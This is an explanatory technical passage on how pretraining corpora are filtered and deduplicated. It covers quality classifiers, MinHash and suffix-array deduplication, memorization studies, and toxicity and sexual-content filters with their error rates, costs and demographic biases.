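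$$b' = b \cdot \frac{h}{k}$$

DCLM's classifier keeps 10% of documents. If it also keeps 10% of the harmful ones, their number falls by 90% but their share of the corpus stays the same. If it keeps 30% (an invented figure) of some well-written kind of harmful text, the number of those documents falls by 70% but their share triples.

Some refinements that keep more good text also make it easier for harmful text to get through. Gowtham and colleagues follow *GneissWeb* (2025) in using two quality classifiers, and they keep a page if either score is high enough. They got 50 billion tokens from a crawl that yielded 40 billion with DCLM's method, but a harmful page also needs a high score from only one classifier to pass.

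Ettinger and colleagues sort pages into 24 topics, one of which is "Adult Content", and rank them by quality within each topic, so they compare an adult page only with other adult pages. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and compared how the models performed on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

Developers who want to remove harmful text need other filters. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese language model, lists safety filtering and quality filtering as separate steps. The safety step uses blocklists and classifiers for pornography and toxicity.

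### When unfiltered text wins

There is good evidence that quality filtering improves a model's test scores at ordinary training budgets. Li and colleagues compared several methods on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The rules alone gave an average score of 27.5, and adding fastText raised it to 30.2. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. The models trained on text selected by their method did better across eight benchmarks than those trained on a random sample.

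In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and colleagues asked whether this would still hold with unlimited computing power. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the unfiltered text used to build DCLM, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss any model could reach, no matter how many times it trained on the same text.

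They made the most detailed comparison on the smallest pool:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the rules (RefinedWeb) | 13% | 87 million |
| Rules, deduplication and quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% | 14 million |

The model with 15 million parameters did better with rule-based filtering, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts, so training on raw web text eventually made these models better even at predicting clean, educational text. Results on three question-answering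 benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

Because 14 million tokens could be too few to train on, Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Large enough models still did better when trained on the unfiltered pool.

They also deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. The junk made small models worse. At 330 million parameters, though, most of the models trained on shuffled pages did better than the model trained without them, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn from it. Random strings have no such associations, but they also did less damage to larger models. The researchers suspect that a large model has enough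 capacity to handle junk separately from good text, while in a small model the two interfere.

False text is different, because a model cannot set it aside so easily if it looks just like true text. Mohri and colleagues analyse this with a simplified model. Let $q$ be the share of the relevant training text that gives the right answer, and let $r$ be the fraction of wrong text that a filter keeps divided by the fraction of right text that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the penalty on the right answer by

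$$-\log\big(q + (1-q)\,r\big)$$

The filter improves the model if $r$ is below 1 and makes it worse if $r$ is above 1, as with a quality classifier that scores fluent false text above clumsy true text. In medical genetics, the reported counts of supporting and contradicting pages, 2.80 and 0.23, give $q \approx 0.92$, so even a perfect filter, with $r = 0$, would lower the penalty by only 0.08. If half the relevant text were wrong, a perfect filter would lower it by 0.69.

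### How far away the crossover is

Larger pools need much more training before the unfiltered text gives better results than the filtered text. With a model of 1 billion parameters, the unfiltered pool overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. From these trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool would give better results than training on the RefinedWeb version at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, where a FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation.

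That figure is an extrapolation to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested. Their two ways of calculating it agree, but both rest on the same small experiments. They put the largest current pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 2,000 times less than that figure, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. Training is usually estimated to take $6MN$ FLOPs for $M$ parameters and $N$ tokens. At 600 tokens per parameter, one of the ratios they assume, $10^{30}$ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the whole pool.

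The results at ordinary budgets are compatible with the bitter lesson, because discarding text does little harm if the model would never have been trained on it. Li and colleagues trained their main model on 2.6 trillion tokens, fewer than the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline alone. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens, so developers of very large models have reason to loosen their filters well before $10^{30}$ FLOPs. There is already some evidence that they can. *Blu-WERP* cites a finding from Nemotron-CC, another web corpus, that not applying the usual rules to pages a quality classifier had already selected gave more text without making the model worse.

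Mohri and colleagues measured only loss and benchmark scores, so their results don't settle whether to filter for safety. They did not test whether the models produced abuse, knew anything dangerous or had picked up a backdoor, and they did no fine-tuning. Their results may also be a reason to worry about what filters miss. If a large model can learn from pages with the words in random order, it can presumably also learn from a badly written page of dangerous instructions that would teach a smaller model little.

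## Removing duplicate text

Filters for form and quality score one page at a time, while deduplication compares pages with one another. Deduplication treats harmful and harmless text alike, but it changes how often a model is trained on each.

### Why developers remove repeats

C4 contained a 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used examples like this to argue for stricter deduplication. A model learns little from the sixty-thousandth copy of a sentence, but each copy takes as much computing to process as new text.

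The sentence also appeared 61 times in C4's validation set, the text that developers hold back to test a model. About 4.6% of the documents in that set had a near-copy in the training data, as did 14.4% in RealNews, a corpus of news articles. A model can do well on such documents by memorizing them. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a loss per token (a measure of prediction error) of about 2.3 on test sentences with near-copies in its training data and about 3.2 on the others.

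Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize text and reproduce it word for word. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, then had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens the model wrote belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. For the models trained on the deduplicated versions, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%.

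Deduplication was already common by 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) lists only two larger models, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, that were known to have been trained without it.

### Identical documents and passages

To find identical documents, a program computes a hash of each one, a short string that depends on every character. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the program goes through the documents in order, keeps a list of the hashes seen so far, and drops any document whose hash is already on the list. This takes little computing, so it usually comes first. For the open language model *K2-V2* (2025), this step removed about 17% of the documents. But if one copy of an article has a different date at the top, its hash is different and both copies stay.

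A suffix array can find a repeated passage inside documents that otherwise differ. The program joins the whole corpus into one long string and sorts all its suffixes, the stretches that run from some position to the end. For the string "banana", the sorted suffixes are:

*a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*

Any repeated passage begins at least two suffixes, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other, so the program only needs to compare neighbours. In "banana", the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours because "ana" occurs twice. Lee and colleagues looked for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens and removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4.

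A suffix array for a whole web corpus is expensive, so developers usually divide the corpus into parts, called shards, and search each one separately. Copies in different shards are never compared. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out the effect in a simplified model. Suppose that each of $C$ copies of a passage lands in one of $N$ shards at random, and that the program deletes every copy in a shard that contains more than one. A copy survives only if all the others land elsewhere, so the expected share of survivors is

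$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

Deduplicating each shard separately removes heavily repeated text but leaves lightly repeated text almost untouched. With 50 shards, if a passage occurs in 5 documents, 92% of its copies remain. If it occurs in 100 documents, about 14% remain, and if it occurs in 500, it will probably disappear altogether.

### Near-copies and MinHash

Many copies differ by a few words. Lee and colleagues found pages in C4 that advertised flights in identical sentences, with different airports and dates. MinHash, the most common method for finding such pages, works on overlapping sequences of words. Take this sentence:

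*Prune your apple tree in late winter while it is dormant.*

It contains nine sequences of three words: "prune your apple", "your apple tree" and so on up to "it is dormant". If a second copy has "early" instead of "late", three of its nine sequences change. The two sentences then share 6 sequences and contain 12 different ones between them. Their Jaccard similarity $s$ is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different ones:

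$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{6}{12} = 0.5$$

Calculating $s$ for every pair of documents would take too long. Olmo 3 had 12.7 billion documents at this stage, or about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short signature and uses the signatures to pick out pairs worth comparing.

If all possible word sequences were put in a random order, one of each document's sequences would come first. For two documents, every sequence in $A \cup B$ is equally likely to be the earliest of that set. The documents have the same first sequence exactly when this earliest sequence occurs in both, which has probability $s$. Recording a document's first sequence in each of 100 random orders gives it a signature of 100 values.

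The program then divides the signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values, for example 20 bands of 5. It compares two documents only if all the values in at least one band agree. The chance of this for a given band is $s^r$, so the chance that it happens in no band is $(1-s^r)^b$. The chance that the program pairs the documents is therefore

$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

For three altered copies of the pruning sentence, 20 bands of 5 give these results:

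| Change | Shared sequences | Different sequences | $s$ | Chance of pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dormant" becomes "resting" | 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9996 |
| "late" becomes "early" | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| "late" becomes "early" and "your" becomes "the" | 4 | 14 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Changing one word lowers $s$ a lot because the sentence is so short. On a 500-word page, the same change leaves $s$ at about 0.98, even with five-word sequences.

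Developers choose $b$ and $r$ to decide how similar two pages must be:

| Setting | $s=0.3$ | $s=0.5$ | $s=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.9996 |
| 14 bands of 8, used for *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 450 bands of 20, used by Lee and colleagues | Almost 0 | 0.0004 | 0.995 |

The last setting separates similar from dissimilar pages most sharply, but it needs a signature of 9,000 values for every document.

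Most pipelines check the pairs before removing anything. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) joins only pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.8 into clusters and keeps one document from each cluster. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C are less similar. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight language model, describes a stricter check that counts how many tokens must change to turn one document into the other. To save time, Reflection skips this check for some very repetitive clusters and accepts some false positives.

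### Copies that share only their meaning

A thorough paraphrase may share almost no five-word sequences with the original. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* notes more generally that Jaccard similarity measures shared characters rather than shared meaning.

Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used SemDeDup to build a corpus of web pages about manufacturing. The method sorted the pages' embeddings into 1,000 clusters, then removed pages whose embeddings were too close to another page's in the same cluster. Together with MinHash, it removed about 80% of the pages.

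Semantic deduplication can catch rewordings that MinHash misses, but what it catches depends on what the embedding represents. A false medical claim and its correction share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so a loose threshold could treat them as duplicates. Neither Ettinger and colleagues nor Reflection list a semantic stage among the deduplication steps for their general corpora.

### Spam, planted passages and rebuttals

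Deduplication works best against text copied onto thousands of pages. The largest cluster Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 documents. If a cluster like that consists of spam, deleting all but one document removes nearly all of it without a classifier having to recognize it as spam.

A larger share of copies survives when the set is small, again because of sharding. Ettinger and colleagues split the Olmo 3 corpus into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each one separately. If pages were assigned to shards at random, about 15 of 20 near-copies of a page would survive this stage, since most would be alone in their shard. The next stage used suffix arrays to find repeated passages, but it also searched within shards, using a separate set of 56.

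FineWeb deduplicated each crawl separately, so a page that stays online can enter the corpus once per crawl. When Wang and colleagues ran MinHash on a 6.28-trillion-token version of FineWeb-Edu as a whole, 1.01 trillion tokens remained.

A passage planted in many different pages is much harder to find. Suppose two 1,000-word pages share a 100-word comment and nothing else. They have 96 of 1,896 five-word sequences in common, so $s$ is about 0.05. With 20 bands of 5, the chance of pairing them is about 7 in a million. A suffix array could find the comment, but only if the copies are in the same shard and match exactly for at least 50 tokens. This fits the finding in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that deduplication did not stop planted comments.

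Developers can find a short text inside a long page if they know what to look for. To remove test questions, Reflection measures what share of a question's 13-token sequences appears in a training document, and removes the document if the share is 30% or more. The document's length makes no difference. By the same measure, the planted comment would score 100% on both pages, but someone would first have to put it on a list of texts to search for.

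Deduplication can also remove text that argues against harmful text. For example, one page might contain an 800-word hoax and another the same hoax below a 100-word warning. The pages share 796 of 896 five-word sequences, so $s$ is 0.89 and MinHash will almost certainly pair them. If 99 sites carry the hoax alone, one carries it with the warning, and the program keeps one of the 100 pages at random, the warning has a 1% chance of being kept. Reflection's pipeline instead keeps the page that ranks higher for source and quality, so the warning is more likely to be kept if it is on a reputable site.

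Removing repeated passages causes a different problem. A program may cut the quoted hoax out of a fact-check and leave the words "none of this is true" without the claim they refer to. Lee and colleagues noted a related risk: the line that names a text's author often appears on many pages, so the program may delete that line and keep the text. They did not investigate how often this happens.

### One copy or none

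Most MinHash pipelines keep one document from each cluster, so even the most widely copied harmful text stays in the corpus. A single copy of dangerous instructions still contains all the information. Later steps may also bring repeats back. FineWeb2 repeats some documents according to how many duplicates they had, and Ettinger and colleagues repeat high-quality documents up to seven times.

Deleting every copy would solve this problem, but it would also remove anything that many sites quote, including laws, famous speeches and public-health warnings. Some evidence suggests that even keeping one copy of every passage is too strict. Wang and colleagues divided documents into lines and sentences and found that those occurring two to four times made up more than a fifth of the text. These included ordinary paragraphs and quotations, while text repeated far more often was mostly menus, licences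 and advertisements.

They therefore tried a rule that depends on length and frequency. It keeps about a dozen copies of a short line that occurs 33 times, but one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. They then trained the same kind of model on 295 billion tokens from each version of FineWeb-Edu:

| Deduplication | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None beyond what FineWeb-Edu already had | 51.89 |
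| MinHash | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each passage | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then suffix arrays in shards | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then the new rule | 52.90 |

These gaps are small enough that another training run might change the order. The new rule also doesn't protect rebuttals. When only one copy of a long passage can stay, it is usually the one in the document with the lowest identification number, which could be either the hoax or the fact-check.

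### What models still memorize

Studies agree that models memorize repeated text more, but they differ on how quickly memorization grows with the number of copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that it grows faster than the number of copies, so that models seldom memorize text with few duplicates. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that it grows with the logarithm of that number, so that going from 10 copies to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Cutting a thousand copies to ten would remove nearly all the risk under the first finding but leave a good part of it under the second. Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorize text, according to the evidence summarized in *FictionalQA* (2025).

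*Merlin* cites experiments by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye in which near-copies of a text contributed to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that their models trained on deduplicated text were still more likely to copy the continuation of a passage that had duplicates in the original C4. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that any method fast enough for a large corpus will miss some duplicates.

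Translations are one kind of duplicate these methods miss. FineWeb2's developers, for example, deduplicated each language separately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a test of whether a multilingual model would reproduce 965 of its training documents. The model did not reproduce most of them, but one of the exceptions was an Estonian medical text, which it reproduced in part. That text had appeared five times in the training data, which also contained translations of it.

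Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested the largest Olmo 3 base model, whose training text had gone through all three stages of deduplication. When the model wrote 10,000 texts without a prompt, 41.4% of them contained a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from its training data. In a sample of 100 matches, 72 were code or coding exercises. The opening of a typical copied passage occurred between 18 and 71 times in the training data, depending on the kind of prompt, which is too often for the deliberate repetition of good documents to be the only cause.

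Copying was much rarer when the prompt was an everyday sentence. Across the tested models, fewer than 1% of the outputs from these prompts contained a copied passage. The models were all base models, and fine-tuning could raise or lower these rates.

Some of the copied text had no duplicates, so better deduplication would not have prevented the copying. In 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on openly licensed text, produced a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs only once in its corpus. Barmina and colleagues searched for matching words and would not have detected a paraphrase, so a low rate of copying does not show that a model has learned nothing from a harmful text.

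## Filters for toxic and sexual text

Deduplication removes repeated text whether or not it is harmful, so developers who want to keep threats out of a corpus need a filter that detects them. They use four kinds, each needing more computing than the last: word lists, small classifiers, fine-tuned transformers, and large language models that apply a written policy. These filters mostly target abuse and pornography, and weapons-related knowledge needs separate ones.

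### Word lists

Google's developers dropped a document from C4 if it contained a single word from a public list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A search engine loses little by never suggesting "sex", but a corpus filtered with the same list loses every page that contains the word, including pages on sex education. If one reply on the gardening page contained a listed word, the filter would remove the whole page, including the pruning advice. The reply "Only an idiot prunes in winter" would probably pass, because the list consists mostly of sexual words and slurs.

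A word list gives no score, so developers can only make it stricter or looser by editing it. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared the C4 list with one based on HateBase, a database of hateful terms. In their sample of web pages, the five most frequent matches from the C4 list were all sexual or anatomical words. The most frequent matches from the HateBase list included "slave" and "married to", which means it flags sentences from history books and wedding notices.

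Blocklists of web addresses are coarser still, because they filter out whole sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one with about 3.7 million entries for adult content. Its maintainer updates the list two or three times a week.

### Small classifiers trained on comments

*Dolma* (2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute. Its developers trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. They trained both on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labeled for Jigsaw, a Google unit. The classifiers score each sentence, and the pipeline deletes any sentence that scores above the threshold but keeps the rest of the page.

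Scoring each sentence separately stops a long page from diluting an insult. In the earlier fastText example, an insult with a contribution of 5 changed the average of a 500-word page by only 0.005. In "Only an idiot prunes in winter", which has six words and five word pairs, it would change the average by 0.45. But the classifier cannot use the surrounding text, such as a next sentence that condemns the insult.

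The Dolma team tried two very different thresholds and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on each version:

| Threshold | Text removed | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | Lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | Higher |

They still chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. Their quality, toxicity and deduplication filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up. Filtering may also have a drawback that better test scores don't reflect. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues in which models trained on text without toxic passages became worse at recognizing toxicity.

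Classifiers and word lists can give very different pictures of the same corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a word list found 0.01% of C4 documents toxic, while a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter found 5.75%. The word list may have missed subtler abuse, as the paper suggests. But the classifier counted a document as toxic if any of its sentences was, so small errors add up. If it wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless sentences, the share of harmless 30-sentence documents that it flagged would be

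$$1 - 0.998^{30} \approx 5.8\%$$

Classifiers also disagree with one another. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three on the same sentences. Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity, flagged 459 of them at a threshold of 0.8. Profanity-check, a small open-source program, flagged 2,155, and Dolma's hate classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The two may catch different kinds of abuse, or both may make many mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by filters like these.

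### Fine-tuned transformers

A fine-tuned transformer takes word order and context into account. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) describes HateBERT, a version of BERT that researchers trained further on about 43 million tokens from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The extra training gives the model a good representation of abusive language but no rule for what to remove, so developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples.

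Much of the labelled data is the same as for the small classifiers. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide from Nvidia, describes a transformer fine-tuned on 320,000 Jigsaw comments. Its developers wanted it to reproduce Perspective's scores, so they checked how well it agreed with Perspective on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. Good agreement would also mean that the new classifier repeats many of Perspective's mistakes.

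Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a study from Microsoft, tested several transformers on web pages. They used a large language model to label the pages for five kinds of harm, and compared HateBERT as released with versions that they had fine-tuned on such pages:

| Model | Tokens it can take | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT as released | 512 | 63% | 29% |
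| HateBERT, fine-tuned | 512 | 85% | 78% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 512 | 87% | 78% |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 512 | 86% | 79% |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 1,024 | 88% | 81% |

HateBERT did badly even with a threshold of 0.05, chosen to suit the task, because its training had covered hate speech, while the test also covered fraud, self-harm and false medical claims. After fine-tuning, all three models did about equally well, so the choice of labelled examples probably matters more than the choice of model. Mendu and colleagues kept the last version, which has 149 million parameters, and called it HarmFormer. The average page in the DCLM pool has about 1,200 tokens, so even HarmFormer does not process the end of many pages.

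Developers can also combine filters. The pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores each text for harm in two ways and uses the higher score. This raises recall, because one method can catch what the other misses, but it also combines their false positives.

### Judging pages by a written policy

Mendu and colleagues wrote a policy for GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to apply to whole pages. For each of five kinds of harm, the policy labels text as toxic if it does harm, topical if it is about the harm, and safe otherwise.

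| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots | A call for violence against an ethnic group |
| Ideological harm | A study of why people believe conspiracy theories | False medical claims meant to mislead |
| Sexual content | Advice on sexual health | Graphic sexual exploitation |
| Illegal activities | A lesson on computer security | A guide to financial fraud |
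| Self-inflicted harm | A programme for recovering from an eating disorder | A page that glamorizes suicide |

No word list can make this distinction, because the two columns share most of their vocabulary. The judge also doesn't need a threshold, since developers make it stricter by rewriting the policy. The policy also contains examples and an instruction to reason before giving a verdict.

To test the policy, the researchers first had GPT-4o search a million Common Crawl pages for anything remotely related to the five harms. It found about 50,000 candidates. They selected 491 pages, mostly from these, and two specialists labelled each one. HarmFormer was then trained to imitate the judge, so its accuracy is measured against GPT-4o's labels:

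| Toxic text | Judge against specialists: precision / recall | HarmFormer against judge: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73% / 61% | 59% / 44% |
| Ideological harm | 80% / 57% | 64% / 57% |
| Sexual content | 89% / 87% | 92% / 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% / 77% | 77% / 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59% / 83% | 88% / 88% |
| Any of the five | 87% / 79% | 88% / 81% |

Both do well on sexual content and much worse on hate. Many of the errors are on news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them. If HarmFormer caught only harmful pages that the judge would also catch, its recall against the specialists would be the product of the two columns. That is about 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%, overall and 27% for hate and violence.

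Even the judge's figures may be too favourable. The researchers revised the policy to improve its results on the same 491 pages, and harmful pages that the first search missed were unlikely to be among them. There were only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, so that row is especially uncertain.

The policy also works much better with the model it was written for. Recall was 79% with GPT-4o, but only 55% with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 23% with Google's Gemma 2. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test the policy on each one.

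A public test from OpenAI, with 522 toxic and 1,158 harmless texts, allows a comparison on other data. The last column follows from the published precision and recall:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta | 56% | 81% | 29% |
| HarmFormer | 64% | 84% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with the policy | 72% | 91% | 16% |

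The three filters with higher recall than Perspective also flagged at least three times as many harmless texts as it did. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to classify than these texts, so the false-positive rates on a real corpus may be lower.

### What the filters cost to run

Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. We can use this to compare the cost of filtering FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens:

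| Filter | Made from | Unit | How to make it stricter | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | Chosen words | Document | Add words | Very little |
| fastText, as in Dolma | Labelled comments | Sentence | Lower the threshold | About 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 processors |
| HarmFormer | Labelled pages | Up to 1,024 tokens | Lower the threshold | $4.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs at most |
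| Judge with 70 billion parameters | Written policy | Page | Rewrite the policy | $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs |

Training the main DCLM model, with 7 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens, took about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. HarmFormer would add 4% to that, while the judge would need 19 times as much computation as the training, which is why Mendu and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the judge. The Dolma team considered even a model that detects personal data impractical at their scale, so they used text patterns to find email addresses and phone numbers.

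For the largest developers, however, the judge would use about 0.4% as much compute as a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, the size that Mohri and colleagues give for the largest current runs. The judge must also process the policy and write out its reasoning for every page, which could multiply its compute several times, but this would still be a small part of the total.

### Harmful text in three corpora

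Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the policy to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. *Towards Safer Pretraining* gives these shares:

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
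| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Filtering seems to have reduced sexual content, whose share in C4 is less than a quarter of its share in Common Crawl. The sexual content that remains in C4 and FineWeb is also milder. Much of it consists of things like racy descriptions of people, while the sexual content in Common Crawl is mostly explicit pornography.

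Toxic text about hate and ideology makes up a larger share of the filtered corpora than of Common Crawl. One likely reason is that C4 and FineWeb removed many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything left. This also helps explain the increase in topical pages, since both corpora contain more news, health and legal text. The pages may also come from crawls of different years, so the table cannot isolate the effect of any one filter.

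These shares are based on GPT-4o's labels, not confirmed counts. The model's precision was 87% on a test set with a high proportion of toxic pages, and it is probably lower on random pages, where toxic text is rare. The true shares could therefore be smaller.

The researchers also had each of six base models continue 10,376 passages from these pages. The judge labelled 26.7% of the results toxic. The figure was 76% for openings that were already toxic, but the judge saw the opening and the continuation together, so the opening alone could have caused it to label the result toxic. The 12% figure for topical openings is better evidence that the models turn discussion of a harm into harmful text.

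### Which people the filters remove

Text about people does not disappear evenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from a Common Crawl archive and matched the names in them with Wikidata, a public database. This gave them the gender and origin of each person. They used "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They then counted how many mentions each filter would remove:

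| Filter | Western women | Post-colonial women | Western men | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.52% | 0.21% | 0.22% |

Women lose more mentions than men under almost every filter, although there is hardly any difference with Perspective. Part of the gap comes from sexual text about real people. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. A developer may have intended to remove such text. The study only covers people with Wikidata entries, so it provides little evidence about private individuals or about groups mentioned without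 a name.

Two quality filters in the same study instead removed more mentions of men. The one trained to prefer pages resembling popular Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, which raised the share of flagged sentences by a factor of about 1.26 (0.693/0.55). The other, trained on Wikipedia, raised it by less.

### What developers disclose

The survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier covers several generations of models. Developers of early models such as BERT chose trusted sources and did not filter for harm. After researchers drew attention to harmful training data around 2021, more developers described their methods, and some published the code. More recent reports tend to give less detail. For Gemini, Google wrote that it filtered "to remove harmful content based on our policies", but did not describe how. Its Gemma report briefly mentions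 rules and classifiers. Four model families in the survey had toxicity classifiers: Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi-Lightning.

In its 2026 report on Beam, Reflection states in one paragraph that automated filters removed sexual content and personal data from the pretraining text, but it names no classifier and gives no threshold, error rate or share of text removed. It leaves detectors for individual harms to future work. The report does give a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5% for a filter that finds blank pages in scanned documents.

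Outsiders can check the filtering of an open corpus. Google released C4 with and without its filters, so anyone can read what the word list removed, and the Dolma team published its tools along with the text. With Beam, people can download the model and see how it responds. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but fine-tuning also trains it to refuse, so that figure doesn't measure how well the pretraining filter worked.

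Even testing a model for sexual material involving children is difficult. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child abuse, treats it as an open question whether removing 99.9% of such material from training data would be enough. Researchers often cannot access the data, and the law forbids them to generate such images to find out.

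## Subtle and disguised text that filters miss

A classifier can learn to associate certain words with abuse, such as "idiot" in "Only an idiot prunes in winter," but much harmful text contains no such words. Even the GPT-4o judge missed 39% of the hateful pages that specialists had identified. The misses have several causes, and a stricter filter helps with only some of them.

### Meaning that is not in the words

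Suppose someone on the gardening forum writes, "I see the new family at number 9 helped with the pruning. That explains it." Every word is harmless, but readers infer an insult to the family. Irony also relies on inference, as in "Lovely job, the tree won't suffer much longer." A coded term is an ordinary word with a second meaning that only insiders know. If the regulars call newcomers "greenfly", only they will recognise "too many greenfly this year" as an insult rather than a complaint about pests.

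If "greenfly" appears in 990 harmless training comments and 10 insulting ones, a fastText classifier will treat it as evidence that a comment is harmless. A transformer can use the surrounding words, but it also learns from labels, and the people who wrote the labels may not have known the code. (Misspelling a listed word defeats an exact match too, though that disguise depends on how software splits text into tokens.)

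*When to Invoke* (2026) uses the term "implicit hate speech" for hate conveyed through codes, stereotypes and insinuation. It cites research showing that models often rely on mentions of demographic groups to detect such speech. They can therefore miss insinuations that don't name a group and flag neutral sentences that do.

The classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38%) in a set of 4,000 reader comments, even though it classified 94% of the full set correctly. The comments it missed were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context. It also wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless comments, and these were political or emotional.

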